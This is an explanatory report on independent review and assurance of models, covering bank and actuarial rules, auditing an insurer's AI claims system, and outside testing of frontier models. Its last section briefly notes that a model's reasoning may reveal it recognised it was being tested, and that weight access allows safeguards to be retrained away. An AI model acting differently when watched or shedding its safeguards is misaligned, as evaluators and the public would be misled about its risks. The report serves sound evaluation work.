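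Validation generally comes before a model's first use, but the agencies accept that an urgent business need may justify using a model earlier. In that case, sound practice is to tell the people affected about its limitations and to add controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This exception is sensible for a bank that has to respond to a market crisis over a weekend. But staff can also use it to avoid waiting for a slow reviewer, because those who declare a need urgent are often those who want to launch the model. A bank could reduce this risk by giving every exception an expiry date and requiring the validator's agreement to extend it.

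SR 26-2 states that it is not enforceable, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank for not following it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or engage in an "unsafe or unsound practice", a legal term for seriously imprudent banking.

The agencies also excluded generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and agentic AI, because both are new and changing quickly. SR 26-2 still covers other AI models, such as a neural network that estimates whether loan applicants will repay, but not a language model that summarises their letters or an agent that approves small loans. The agencies leave each bank to work out suitable controls for generative and agentic AI from its own risk management practices, so banks have the least guidance on validating the systems whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

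In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, the OCC wrote that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future". It would ask about model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. By 2 December, more than seven months later, the OCC's list of the year's bulletins did not include such a request.

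The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, is a framework for bank examiners. The title is misleading, because the US government now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, following an executive order this autumn. The framework mainly covers generative and agentic systems, so it partly fills the gap that SR 26-2 left.

The OCC bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. It points out that a simple rules-based agent authorized to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. Uses with more serious consequences "may warrant" more independent validation, which is a good principle but tentatively worded. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence*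 (2026), adds that banks may adapt the independence of their model risk work to how quickly a system changes and how much it relies on outside suppliers. It also notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards.

### Less box-ticking, or a weaker guard?

The case for the new approach is that banks had come to treat independence as paperwork. A small bank might validate a stable model every year because it believed its examiner expected this. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025), a bulletin for community banks, had already said that these banks could choose how and how often to validate their models, in proportion to their risks. The *American Banker* article reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 as making room for responsible innovation, and it agrees that applying the old guidance rigidly to language models was slowing thoughtful deployment. Using a separate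 department also doesn't guarantee good work, which two careful people in the same department can do.

One argument for separate reporting lines is that an examiner can verify them easily. An examiner can check within minutes who sets a validator's pay, but needs much longer to find out whether the validator's review was rigorous, especially if the validator dropped an objection before writing anything down. Separate reporting lines do not guarantee a good review, but they make one kind of pressure less likely. The article warns of controls that confirm decisions instead of challenging them, and gives the example of Enron, which had a risk committee.

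A further rule has made it harder for examiners to act on such concerns. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised limits on "matters requiring attention", the formal notices with which examiners tell a bank to fix a problem. Under the OCC's *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), examiners may issue one only if the bank has violated a banking-related law or departed from prudent practice. A departure counts only if it has materially harmed the bank's finances, could reasonably be expected to do so, or could put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. The agencies want examiners to prioritise these financial risks over concerns about policies, process and documentation. The rule took effect on 2 November, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026).

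Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's validator reports to the executive whose bonus depends on the model. Unless the examiner can link this to likely financial harm or a violation of law, they can now make only an informal "supervisory observation", and the bank decides whether to act on it.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that examiners had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations by June. But the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap the limits on supervisory criticism, warning that they could obstruct oversight of risks that AI is increasing, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

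The agencies are right that rigour matters more than structure, which is close to the position in the 2011 guidance. It is more worrying that they have combined a standard that is hard to observe with a promise not to criticise banks for ignoring it. Banks that already take validation seriously will have less paperwork. But in banks where the sales side usually wins arguments, validators can no longer warn that the examiner would object, which was one of their better arguments.

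### What actuaries must do

The actuaries' rules have more force, because they bind individual members who can face discipline. On independent review, however, they ask for surprisingly little.

Under sections 3.6.1 and 3.6.2 of the Actuarial Standards Board's modelling standard, No. 56, an actuary "should" test a model and "should" validate its output, for example by comparing it with past results. Under section 3.6.3, the actuary only "may consider" getting another professional to review the model. In these standards, "may" means an action would be reasonable in many circumstances. An actuary who does not consider a second reviewer has therefore not departed from the standard and has no departure to disclose.

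The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, the professional body for British actuaries, requires members to consider whether someone else should review their work and whether that review should be independent. Its standard, APS X2, defines an independent peer reviewer as someone who is not otherwise involved in the work and has enough experience and expertise to have taken responsibility for it. The definition deals well with self-review and competence, but it does not cover pay or reporting lines, so a qualified colleague who shares the team's launch bonus could still count as independent. A member can also comply with the standard by considering independent review and reasonably deciding against it.

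The Financial Reporting Council's general actuarial standard, TAS 100, requires models to be fit for purpose and to have sufficient controls and testing. The council's October 2024 guidance on models includes examples involving AI but adds no requirements, so actuaries still have to judge whether a model needs an independent reviewer.

The insurer could use APS X2's definition of a reviewer and add the bank regulators' conditions on incentives and influence. That would be stricter than either the American or the British actuarial standard.

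### Does internal review catch mistakes?

There is little public evidence on how many errors internal validators find in AI systems. Companies rarely publish validation reports, and a report of a successful validation would not show what the validators missed. The best available evidence comes from related kinds of work.

A well-documented failure of internal review occurred at JPMorgan Chase in January 2012, nine months after regulators issued SR 11-7. The bank's model review group approved a new model for measuring the risk of a portfolio of credit derivatives, which are contracts that pay out when borrowers get into difficulty. The model roughly halved the measured risk. The bank's investigators later found that a spreadsheet behind it divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to use their average, which made the result half what it should have been. They also found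 some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the business, and might have been more willing to overlook flaws as a result. The bank lost about $6 billion on the portfolio, although the faulty model was only one of the causes.

Both sides of the argument about SR 26-2 can use this case. The bank's separate review group did not prevent the mistake, so separation alone was not enough. But stronger independence is supposed to resist this kind of pressure from the business. A single disaster also cannot show how often such groups catch errors.

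Experiments with planted errors can measure detection rates. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko asked 60 students to look for errors that he had put into a spreadsheet. Working alone, they found 63% of them on average, and in groups of three they found 83%. If each person had missed errors independently of the others, three people would together have found about 95%:

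1 − (1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.95.

The shortfall suggests that some errors were hard for everyone to find, although groups may also have talked themselves out of correct findings. Colleagues with the same training and assumptions probably share more blind spots than strangers, so a third reviewer from the same team may help less than a manager expects. The participants were students with no deadline or boss to please, so the experiment measured skill but not resistance to pressure.

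Outside reviewers also miss many errors. *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter and colleagues, 2008) reports that 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal, found on average about three of the nine major errors in each paper they were sent. They had no stake in the papers, but they had limited time and could not inspect the underlying data. An internal reviewer who has a week and full access to the insurer's files might well find more than an outsider who has an afternoon and a summary.

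The closest evidence from AI comes from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, where three expert reviewers missed serious faults in at least 16% of the problems.

The insurer can measure its own reviewers in a similar way. Someone outside the review could plant 20 errors in a copy of the test file, such as a wrong version number, an abandoned run left out of the file, or test claims that the developers had already used. If a reviewer finds 15, the detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 51% to 91%. That estimate is too imprecise to rank two good reviewers, but it would reveal a reviewer who approves everything. The person who planted the errors must keep a list of them and make sure none enters the real record.

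### When the company gains from the error

Internal safeguards work best when the organisation as a whole wants the right answer. If a bank's model underestimates losses on its loans, the bank eventually pays for the mistake. The sales team may want to ignore the problem, but the board and shareholders have good reason to support a validator who finds it.

The insurer's claims system is different because the company can profit from its errors. If the average claim is worth £5,000, the 200 wrongful rejections that careless handlers would let through save the company £1 million a year, before any complaints or fines. Moving the reviewer to another department does not remove this financial interest, because every department belongs to the company that keeps the money. The bank guidance, SR 26-2, is a poor model here because it defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences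 and ties a model's materiality to its role in the bank's business. An insurer that copied those definitions might give only a light review to a system that harms customers but costs the company little.

Colleague review is enough when the organisation itself would suffer most of the harm from an error, or when the people affected would quickly notice the error and could easily get it corrected. It is not enough when the organisation profits from errors that outsiders cannot easily detect, or when no one on its staff has the necessary expertise.

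| Use of AI at the insurer | Suitable reviewer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting subject lines for internal emails | A teammate | Staff see each suggestion and can ignore it. |
| Sorting new claims into queues | A colleague from another department | A mistake causes a delay that staff can notice and correct. |
| Forecasting the total cost of next year's claims | The validation unit, with power to delay use | The insurer loses money if the forecast is wrong. |
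| Recommending which claims to reject | The validation unit, and an outsider before first use | The insurer gains from wrongful rejections, and many customers will not know that they should complain. |
| Supporting a public claim that the system treats age groups fairly | An outsider | The public cannot judge how much pressure the insurer's own staff were under. |

An outside reviewer does not have to repeat every test of an insurer's claims system. This reduces the cost for small insurers, which may object that they cannot afford outside review. The reviewer could draw 236 recommended rejections at random and check the final decision on each, which would take 59 hours at fifteen minutes a file. Finding no more than one wrongful rejection would support the insurer's limit of 2% with 95% confidence. The reviewer should draw the sample personally, because an insurer that chose the files could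 leave out the claims about gradual damage.

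## What can an outside auditor's opinion on an AI system establish?

The insurer wants to tell customers that Release 4.2 of its claims system treats older and younger people fairly. To support this claim, it could hire an accounting firm for an assurance engagement. In such an engagement, an independent practitioner gathers evidence and reports whether a subject meets stated criteria. The firm's opinion can give readers good reason to believe a specific statement about the system, but not that the system is good in general. Readers who see a famous firm's name may miss this difference.

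### How an assurance engagement works

The main international rules are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants. It covers assurance on almost anything except historical financial information, so it can apply to AI systems even though it was not written with them in mind. A practitioner may not claim to follow the standard without meeting its requirements, but the standard does not require the insurer to hire anyone.

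Every engagement has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the insurer, is responsible for the subject matter being examined. The intended users, here mainly customers, rely on the report. The practitioner, here the accounting firm, cannot take either of the other roles.

The standard separates the subject from the statement about it. Here the subject is how the system and its handlers decide claims, and the statement might be the approval rate for each age group. The criteria are the rules for deriving the statement from the subject, such as what counts as an approval and how large a gap is acceptable.

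Before accepting the work, the firm must establish that the criteria are suitable and available to the users, that it can expect to get the evidence it needs, and that the engagement has a rational purpose. If any of these conditions is not met and the insurer cannot fix the problem, the firm must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless a law requires it to. The firm must also refuse if the insurer imposes restrictions, such as withholding the claim files, that the firm expects will prevent it from reaching a conclusion.

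The firm then looks for places where the statement could be materially wrong. The insurer may have recorded some ages incorrectly, included decisions by an older release, or left out awkward cases. To check, the firm might trace a sample of decisions back to the original files, recalculate the rates, and compare the dates with the system's logs. It has to consider evidence both for and against the statement, and it documents its work so that an experienced outsider could follow it.

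If the firm finds a material error that the insurer will not correct, it must say so. In a *qualified* conclusion, the firm accepts the statement except for a particular problem, and in an *adverse* conclusion, it rejects the statement because the problem is pervasive. If the firm could not get enough evidence, it may *disclaim*, or decline to give, a conclusion.

In an attestation engagement, the most common arrangement, the insurer measures its own approval rates and the firm checks them. In a direct engagement, the firm measures them itself. This suits the claims system better, because the insurer gains from wrongful rejections and should not choose which files to count. American standards also allow direct examinations of AI, because they exclude only subjects that have their own section in the standards, and AI does not have one.

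### Reasonable and limited assurance

The IAASB standard defines two levels of assurance. For *reasonable* assurance, the firm reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For *limited* assurance, it accepts a higher risk and does less work, often relying more on questioning staff and comparing figures, and less on testing controls or getting evidence from outside the company. Americans call the first an examination and the second a review.

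The two conclusions sound different. These versions, adapted to the insurer, follow the pattern of the standard's examples.

| Level | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Reasonable | "In our opinion, the insurer's statement about approval rates is fairly stated in all material respects." |
| Limited | "On the basis of our work, nothing has come to our attention that leads us to believe the insurer's statement is materially wrong." |

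The weight of the limited conclusion depends heavily on how much the firm checked. Suppose the insurer recorded the wrong outcome for 3% of claims. A firm that checks 25 randomly chosen files has about a 47% chance of finding none of these errors, while a firm that checks 150 has about a 1% chance. Either firm, if it found none, could truthfully write that nothing had come to its attention. The standard therefore requires a limited assurance report to summarise the work and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

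Neither level of assurance has a numerical threshold. Auditors use professional judgement to decide what risk is "acceptably low", so a reader cannot treat reasonable assurance as equivalent to 95% statistical confidence. A report on an AI system should give the number of cases tested and the uncertainty in the results, as well as the level of assurance.

Under the standard, a practitioner who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance may not switch to limited assurance for that reason. If the terms of the engagement change, the practitioner may not ignore evidence obtained before the change.

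### Why "fair" is not enough

Under the IAASB standard, suitable criteria have five characteristics:

- *Relevance*: they produce information that helps users make decisions.
- *Completeness*: they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect those decisions.
- *Reliability*: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
- *Neutrality*: they produce information free from bias.
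- *Understandability*: users can understand the result.

The standard adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. "The system is fair" is not a reliable criterion, because one auditor might compare approval rates while another compares errors on valid claims. *AI assessments*, a July 2025 paper by the accountancy body ACCA and the accounting firm EY, warns that broad terms such as "fairness", "trustworthiness" and "transparency" are ambiguous unless defined further, and that vague criteria can make it difficult to provide any assurance.

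The insurer therefore tries something narrower, setting a minimum ratio of 0.80 between the approval rate for customers aged 65 and over and the rate for younger customers. It then randomly draws claims that Release 4.2 handled between July and September until it has 1,000 decided claims from each group. The draw also includes 170 claims that older customers withdrew before a decision and 10 that younger customers withdrew.

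| Rule for withdrawn claims | Aged 65 and over | Younger | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 810 of 1,000 approved (81%) | 880 of 1,000 approved (88%) | 0.92 |
| Count them as not approved | 810 of 1,170 approved (69%) | 880 of 1,010 approved (87%) | 0.79 |

With the same records, the system passes under one rule and fails under the other. Neither rule is obviously wrong, because some customers withdraw a claim after finding the missing necklace and others because they are tired of sending documents. But the insurer has to choose a rule before it sees the results, and tell readers which one.

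An auditor could then give an opinion on a statement such as: "In random samples of 1,000 decided claims from each age group, handled by Release 4.2 between July and September, the approval rate for customers aged 65 and over was at least 0.80 times the rate for younger customers. These figures leave out withdrawn claims, which numbered 170 and 10 respectively." Another auditor with the same files should reach the same conclusion, and a customer can see what the statement leaves out.

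The auditor should still ask whether the statement would mislead people. The insurer could meet its threshold while wrongly rejecting more valid claims from older customers. If customers would read the statement as a promise about valid claims, the criteria are incomplete. Under the standard, criteria designed for a particular engagement are unsuitable if they lead to a misleading statement or report. The insurer would then also need to compare approval rates for valid claims, which would require experienced handlers to decide the claims afresh.

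### Who chooses the criteria?

An auditor's job is easier when a recognised body has already set the criteria. Under the IAASB standard, criteria in law are presumed suitable unless there is evidence otherwise. The same presumption applies to criteria that recognised experts issue through a transparent process, if they are relevant to what users need to know. AI has few such criteria, unlike financial accounting.

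A 2025 joint report by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and its Canadian counterpart calls the lack of suitable criteria one of the more prominent obstacles. According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the report suggests that the responsible party or the party hiring the auditor could select the criteria; in the insurer's case, these are the same company.

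Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the audit software company Caseware, describes "scope negotiation" in the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, an article about accountants as evaluators of AI systems. Before the examination, the vendor considers its AI risks and what it is trying to guard against, and its conclusions later help determine the criteria. Some negotiation is unavoidable when no comprehensive framework exists, and a vendor usually knows its system better than the auditor does. But the insurer could steer the discussion towards data security, where it expects to do well, and away from wrongful rejections.

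Under the IAASB standard, an engagement is more likely to have a rational purpose if the intended users helped to select the criteria. As a partial remedy, the insurer could agree the age groups, the rule for withdrawn claims and the minimum ratio with a consumer organisation before anyone measures the results. Few customers would read the full report, but the organisation would have represented their interests when the criteria were chosen.

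Some criteria do exist for narrower uses. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, including selection or scoring rates by characteristics such as race and sex. An auditor can check these rates and find a gap between groups, but the law sets no minimum ratio for judging whether the gap is acceptable. ACCA and EY note that the bias assessments required in Colorado and Illinois differ from New York's.

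Germany's institute of public auditors has gone further with a voluntary standard for auditing AI systems, IDW PS 861, issued in March 2023. It sets out ethical, legal, traceability, security and performance criteria. The auditor examines the company's description of its system, including management's commentary on whether the system meets the chosen criteria, and gives reasonable assurance. This structure is useful, but a company that selects an ethical criterion still has to define it precisely enough for two auditors to reach the same judgment.

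### Auditing the process or the results

ACCA and EY group AI assessments into three overlapping kinds. Applied to the insurer, they answer different questions.

| Assessment | Question | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Does the insurer have suitable policies, procedures and people to manage the system? | How often the system rejects valid claims |
| Conformity | Does the system meet a particular law, regulation or standard? | Any harm that the law or standard does not cover |
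| Performance | Do measured results, such as accuracy or approval rates, meet stated limits? | Results for other uses, versions and groups |

Organisations often seek assessment against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies and procedures an organisation uses to govern its development and use of AI. Such an assessment is both a governance assessment and a conformity assessment. ACCA and EY explain how an assurance provider could carry one out under the IAASB standard, and certification bodies also audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

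Suppose the insurer has a policy that the head of risk must approve every release, a register of AI risks, and a procedure for investigating complaints. An auditor could find that all of these meet ISO/IEC 42001. This would be good evidence that the insurer is organised to notice and correct problems, but the auditor would not have measured how many valid claims Release 4.2 rejects, and ISO/IEC 42001 sets no limit on that number.

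A speaker from the British Standards Institution (BSI), which certifies organisations, made the same distinction at a conference held by the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW). According to ICAEW's *What is AI assurance in practice?* (2025), he said that testing covers products while certification covers the organisation. The insurer could therefore truthfully advertise its certification, but it would mislead customers by presenting the certificate as proof that its claims decisions are accurate.

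Governance assurance is still useful because performance results describe the past, and the IAASB standard does not require the practitioner to keep testing after the date of the report. If the supplier replaces the model in October, an opinion covering July to September provides little evidence of how the new model performs, but a good governance process should at least ensure that somebody tests it. For a system that can cause serious harm, the insurer needs assurance on both governance and performance.

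There is also a risk that no auditor gives an opinion on the behaviour customers experience. Carrie Kostelec, a senior manager at the AICPA, told the *Journal of Accountancy* that engagements on how a system functions are probably more likely at its developer, while engagements at organisations that use the system may focus more on governance. In the insurer's case, an opinion on the supplier's model would not cover the insurer's cut-off scores or handlers.

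### What the profession has changed so far

American accountants work under the AICPA's attestation standards when they provide assurance on subjects other than financial statements. In February 2026, the AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed a major revision of the core standards, and in March it proposed related amendments. The proposals would strengthen risk assessment in examinations and add requirements for using the work of specialists hired by the client's management. They also confirm that accountants cannot provide limited assurance by asking questions alone, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards*.

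These changes would improve AI engagements, but the only new subject-specific sections cover sustainability information. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* reports that comments were due by 30 June and that the rules would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029. The AICPA expects the board to adopt them in 2027. In the meantime, an accountant who examines an AI system must follow the existing general standards and find the AI criteria elsewhere.

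The Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA's ethics committee has also clarified the independence requirements for attestation engagements, effective 15 June 2026. The committee separately asked for comments on which roles to exclude from the definition of an "attest engagement team". The definition could matter for AI work, where a firm may depend on engineers from outside the profession.

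The AICPA has moved faster with a commercial product than with its standards. In October 2026 it launched an assurance certification with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, with a System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 report (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026).

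In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a service company's controls over areas such as security, availability and privacy. A cloud provider's customer might ask for one before handing over its data. Adding criteria for AI agents could help fill the gap in the attestation standards, but focusing on business risk may leave out harm to the insurer's customers.

The AICPA is also revising the criteria for SOC 2 reports and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI. Even so, a SOC 2 report would still be an opinion on controls, and good controls do not guarantee that an AI system's decisions are accurate.

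At the ICAEW conference in Britain, Mark Cankett, a partner at Deloitte, said the accounting profession could use and develop a great deal of its existing assurance framework for AI. He noted, however, that finance has had over 200 years to work out consistent approaches and that AI is much less settled. Lukasz Szpruch of the Alan Turing Institute, a research body, said that AI assurance has no fixed definition and that nobody can evaluate a system without knowing exactly how it will be used.

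### Do accountants have the skill?

An accountant can check that 810 out of 1,000 is 81%, but may not notice that a software setting cuts off part of long claim files. Accountants also have limited experience with AI assurance. In July 2025, CPA Canada's principal of research said many accounting firms were still exploring it as a service (*Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*).

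Accountants address this by using specialists. An engagement team for the claims system might include a machine-learning engineer, a statistician and an experienced claims handler. The IAASB standard requires the accountant to evaluate each expert's competence and objectivity, understand the expert's field well enough, agree on the scope of the work, and judge whether the result is adequate. The accountant remains solely responsible for the conclusion, even when it relies on an expert's work.

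Dividing the work between accountants and engineers is sensible, and accountants bring skills that engineers may lack, such as tracing figures to their source and insisting on evidence for what a client says. But an accountant who knows too little about language models will struggle to judge whether the engineer tested the right things. The standard requires the accountant to have a "sufficient understanding" of the expert's field but sets no minimum, so a buyer should ask who will do the technical work and what similar systems they have tested.

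### Paying the auditor

The insurer chooses the firm, pays its fee and can hire a different one next year. The firm therefore has a reason to avoid upsetting the insurer, even though none of its staff has a bonus that depends on the release. The IAASB standard allows this, since the responsible party may also engage the practitioner.

Accountants must follow independence rules, and a firm that signs a false opinion risks its reputation, its licence and a lawsuit. These deterrents work best when somebody is likely to discover the error. A customer whose valid claim is rejected sees only one decision and cannot tell whether the published approval rates are wrong.

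SOC reports can lose credibility when clients mainly want the document. In the Journal of Accountancy article *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (February 2026), accountants warn about software vendors that promise SOC 2 compliance within weeks or even hours. The vendors' tools are useful because they collect evidence automatically. But most vendors are not accounting firms and cannot sign the reports, so some refer clients to small firms that may each sign large numbers of them.

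Terry O'Brien, a director at the compliance firm Schellman, said that any five of these reports could be identical apart from the client's logo. The article also warns that a rushed examiner may take the client's word on matters that need closer checks. The Journal of Accountancy's later piece *SOC engagements* adds that an arrangement can threaten independence if it limits the accountant's ability to set the scope and timing, obtain evidence or report deficiencies.

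The accountants quoted in the February article work for competitors of the cheap providers, so they have a commercial reason to criticise them. The vendors reply that their tools make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. But others outside the rival firms are also concerned. Writing in *Boardroom* for the magazine *Internal Auditor*, Kelly (2026) told boards to question the reliability of "SOC audit mills", and the AICPA has changed how it inspects this work.

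The same could happen in AI assurance. A vendor might sell an insurer a dashboard that calculates approval rates and recommend a firm to sign the result. If the insurer needs the report only to satisfy a business partner, neither the insurer nor the firm has much reason to ask about the 170 withdrawn claims.

### Inspecting the auditors

The AICPA relies on peer review, in which outside accountants inspect a firm's work. In May 2026, it warned reviewers that looking at a single SOC 2 engagement is often not enough. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, a reviewer who finds warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may select about five engagements led by different partners. The reviewer then compares the reports with each other and with earlier ones.

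Engagements do not conform to professional standards if the firm uses the same risk assessments, sample sizes and testing procedures regardless of each client's risks. The firm may then have to revise its quality management (its internal arrangements for producing good work) or have an outside party review completed engagements. Starting in June, AICPA staff planned to contact the leaders of peer reviews early in the process. In some cases, a subject expert also checks the peer reviewer's work.

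Peer reviewers can easily detect copied work by comparing several files, but they are less likely to detect an incompetent AI engagement that the firm tailored carefully to the client. A reviewer who is an accountant may not notice that the test claims were unlike those the system now receives, or that the developers had already used the test claims to adjust the system. The reviewer would need an AI specialist too. Peer reviews also usually take place only every three years, so customers could rely on a poor opinion for a long time before anyone inspected it.

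The insurer can make its engagement easier to trust by requiring in the contract that the firm draw the sample itself, name the specialists who did the technical work, and publish the full criteria with its conclusion. The insurer also agrees to publish the conclusion even if it is adverse. Otherwise, it could withhold an unfavourable report and hire another firm.

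## On what terms should outsiders test the most capable models?

The insurer can choose among many accounting firms, and its customers keep their own letters and receipts, so an outsider could reconstruct some of the evidence without its help. The developer of a frontier model is in a much stronger position. Few organisations can competently test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank. The technology is secret, so evaluators need the developer's permission to see more than a customer sees. The developer may want to release the model within weeks. It also chooses its examiners, decides when they get access, and sometimes pays them.

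*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal for changing this. Independent auditors would have deep but secure access to non-public information, which they would use to verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. The 48 contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already evaluate frontier models and could gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

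*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, is written from the perspective of the AI developers who are the Forum's members. It describes what they do or have considered doing, and notes that prescribed standards do not yet exist. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is mainly about designing tests that give valid results. The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explains how to choose and run automated tests. AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets out the minimum conditions under which independent evaluators should work.

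All of these are voluntary. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to law, because developers who choose to sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act.

### How much should evaluators see?

Most business customers use a model through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive answers. An evaluator with the same access can find some problems, but refusals are hard to interpret. If a model declines to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, the evaluator learns that a safeguard worked once. The model may still contain the information, and a determined attacker may be able to extract it.

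Developers can solve part of this problem by sharing a version with fewer safeguards. They can also share the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, which may show that the model recognised it was being tested. Access to the weights, the numerical values that training adjusts, lets evaluators retrain the model to remove its safeguards, as someone who stole the weights could.

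Developers who sign the EU code agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to marketed models that pose "systemic", or large-scale, risks. This covers the most capable version, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. A model that is similarly safe to one already assessed, or safer, is exempt. For evaluations more generally, the code calls for "appropriate" access but leaves much of the detail open, so a developer and an evaluator could disagree in good faith about whether it includes access to the model's weights.

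Regulators may get more access than private evaluators. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate models through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, welcomed draft rules that spell out what this means. Under the draft, the Commission could have the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The institute argues that the draft rules would also limit the risk of long legal battles over access. Private evaluators could not invoke these powers.

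Brundage and colleagues link the confidence an audit can give to the access auditors have. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ from the limited and reasonable assurance used in accounting. At the lower levels, auditors rely more heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend level 1, the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at how the company manages risk. Auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company only at level 4, and levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

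The scale makes it harder for a company to present a light review as a deep one. It also implies that no auditor can yet rule out the possibility that the company hid something important, a limit that few readers of a favourable report would guess.

Sometimes evaluators cannot run the tests even if the developer is willing. OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and evidence for a set of large-scale, worst-case experiments rather than run their own. It explained that the needed infrastructure and expertise are not commonly available outside major AI developers. This is a fair reason, but the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch implementation errors that emerge only during testing. An evaluator could reduce this weakness by choosing a few of the experiments, watching the developer's engineers run them, and inspecting the raw output.

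Access also creates security risks, because every additional person or computer with access to a model's weights gives a thief another way in. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank whose project had Google's support, proposes a matrix of access types and security risks, along with common access tiers. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. These precautions seem better than a general refusal, because a developer can object to a particular kind of access and then fix the problem.

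### Short tests make models look safer

A small test of the insurer's claims system may give an error rate that is too high or too low. A hurried test of a frontier model's dangerous abilities is more likely to underestimate them than to overestimate them. Evaluators have to find the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. If they run out of time, they will probably miss some of the model's abilities, and the developer will receive a reassuring result.

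The international network warns that poor elicitation can lead evaluators to underestimate a model, and advises them to record each change they make and its effect on the results. OpenAI's playbook says that many earlier evaluations treated a model like a chatbot and asked it questions. A test of an AI agent may involve hours of activity in a simulated company network, so two weeks may no longer be enough time for testing.

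None of this helps if the developer gives outsiders access only a week before launch. The Frontier Model Forum says developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", but the developers decide when those times are. The Forum also notes, more usefully, that reviews of test methods are most valuable early, while developers can still change the design, and that reviews of the whole safety argument need enough time and several rounds of discussion. A contract could guarantee outsiders a set number of working days with a near-final model, and extend the period if the developer changes the model or the access fails.

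Signatories to the EU code commit to having qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one or they can't find anyone suitable despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that finds nobody must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is practical, but it weakens the requirement most where evaluators are scarcest. A developer that offers unattractive terms may receive few applications and then be free to go ahead without outside evaluation.

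### Whose questions?

The Frontier Model Forum divides outside assessments by their function. In *confirmation*, assessors check the developer's work. They may rerun its tests, examine whether a cybersecurity exercise measures the ability to carry out real attacks or just to solve puzzles, or check whether the results support the conclusion that the model is safe. In *robustness* work, assessors test the same safety claims with methods they choose themselves. In *supplementation*, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

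Outside experts can contribute to testing in several useful ways, but these give the public very different reasons for confidence. A biologist who writes test questions for a developer is working more like a contractor than an examiner. If the developer then announces that "outside experts tested the model", readers cannot tell whether anyone was free to look for problems the developer had not considered.

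The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold. This is sensible if the model is in fact that far away, but the usual evidence for that is the developer's own testing. If those tests missed a dangerous ability, assessors who only check them could miss it for the same reason.

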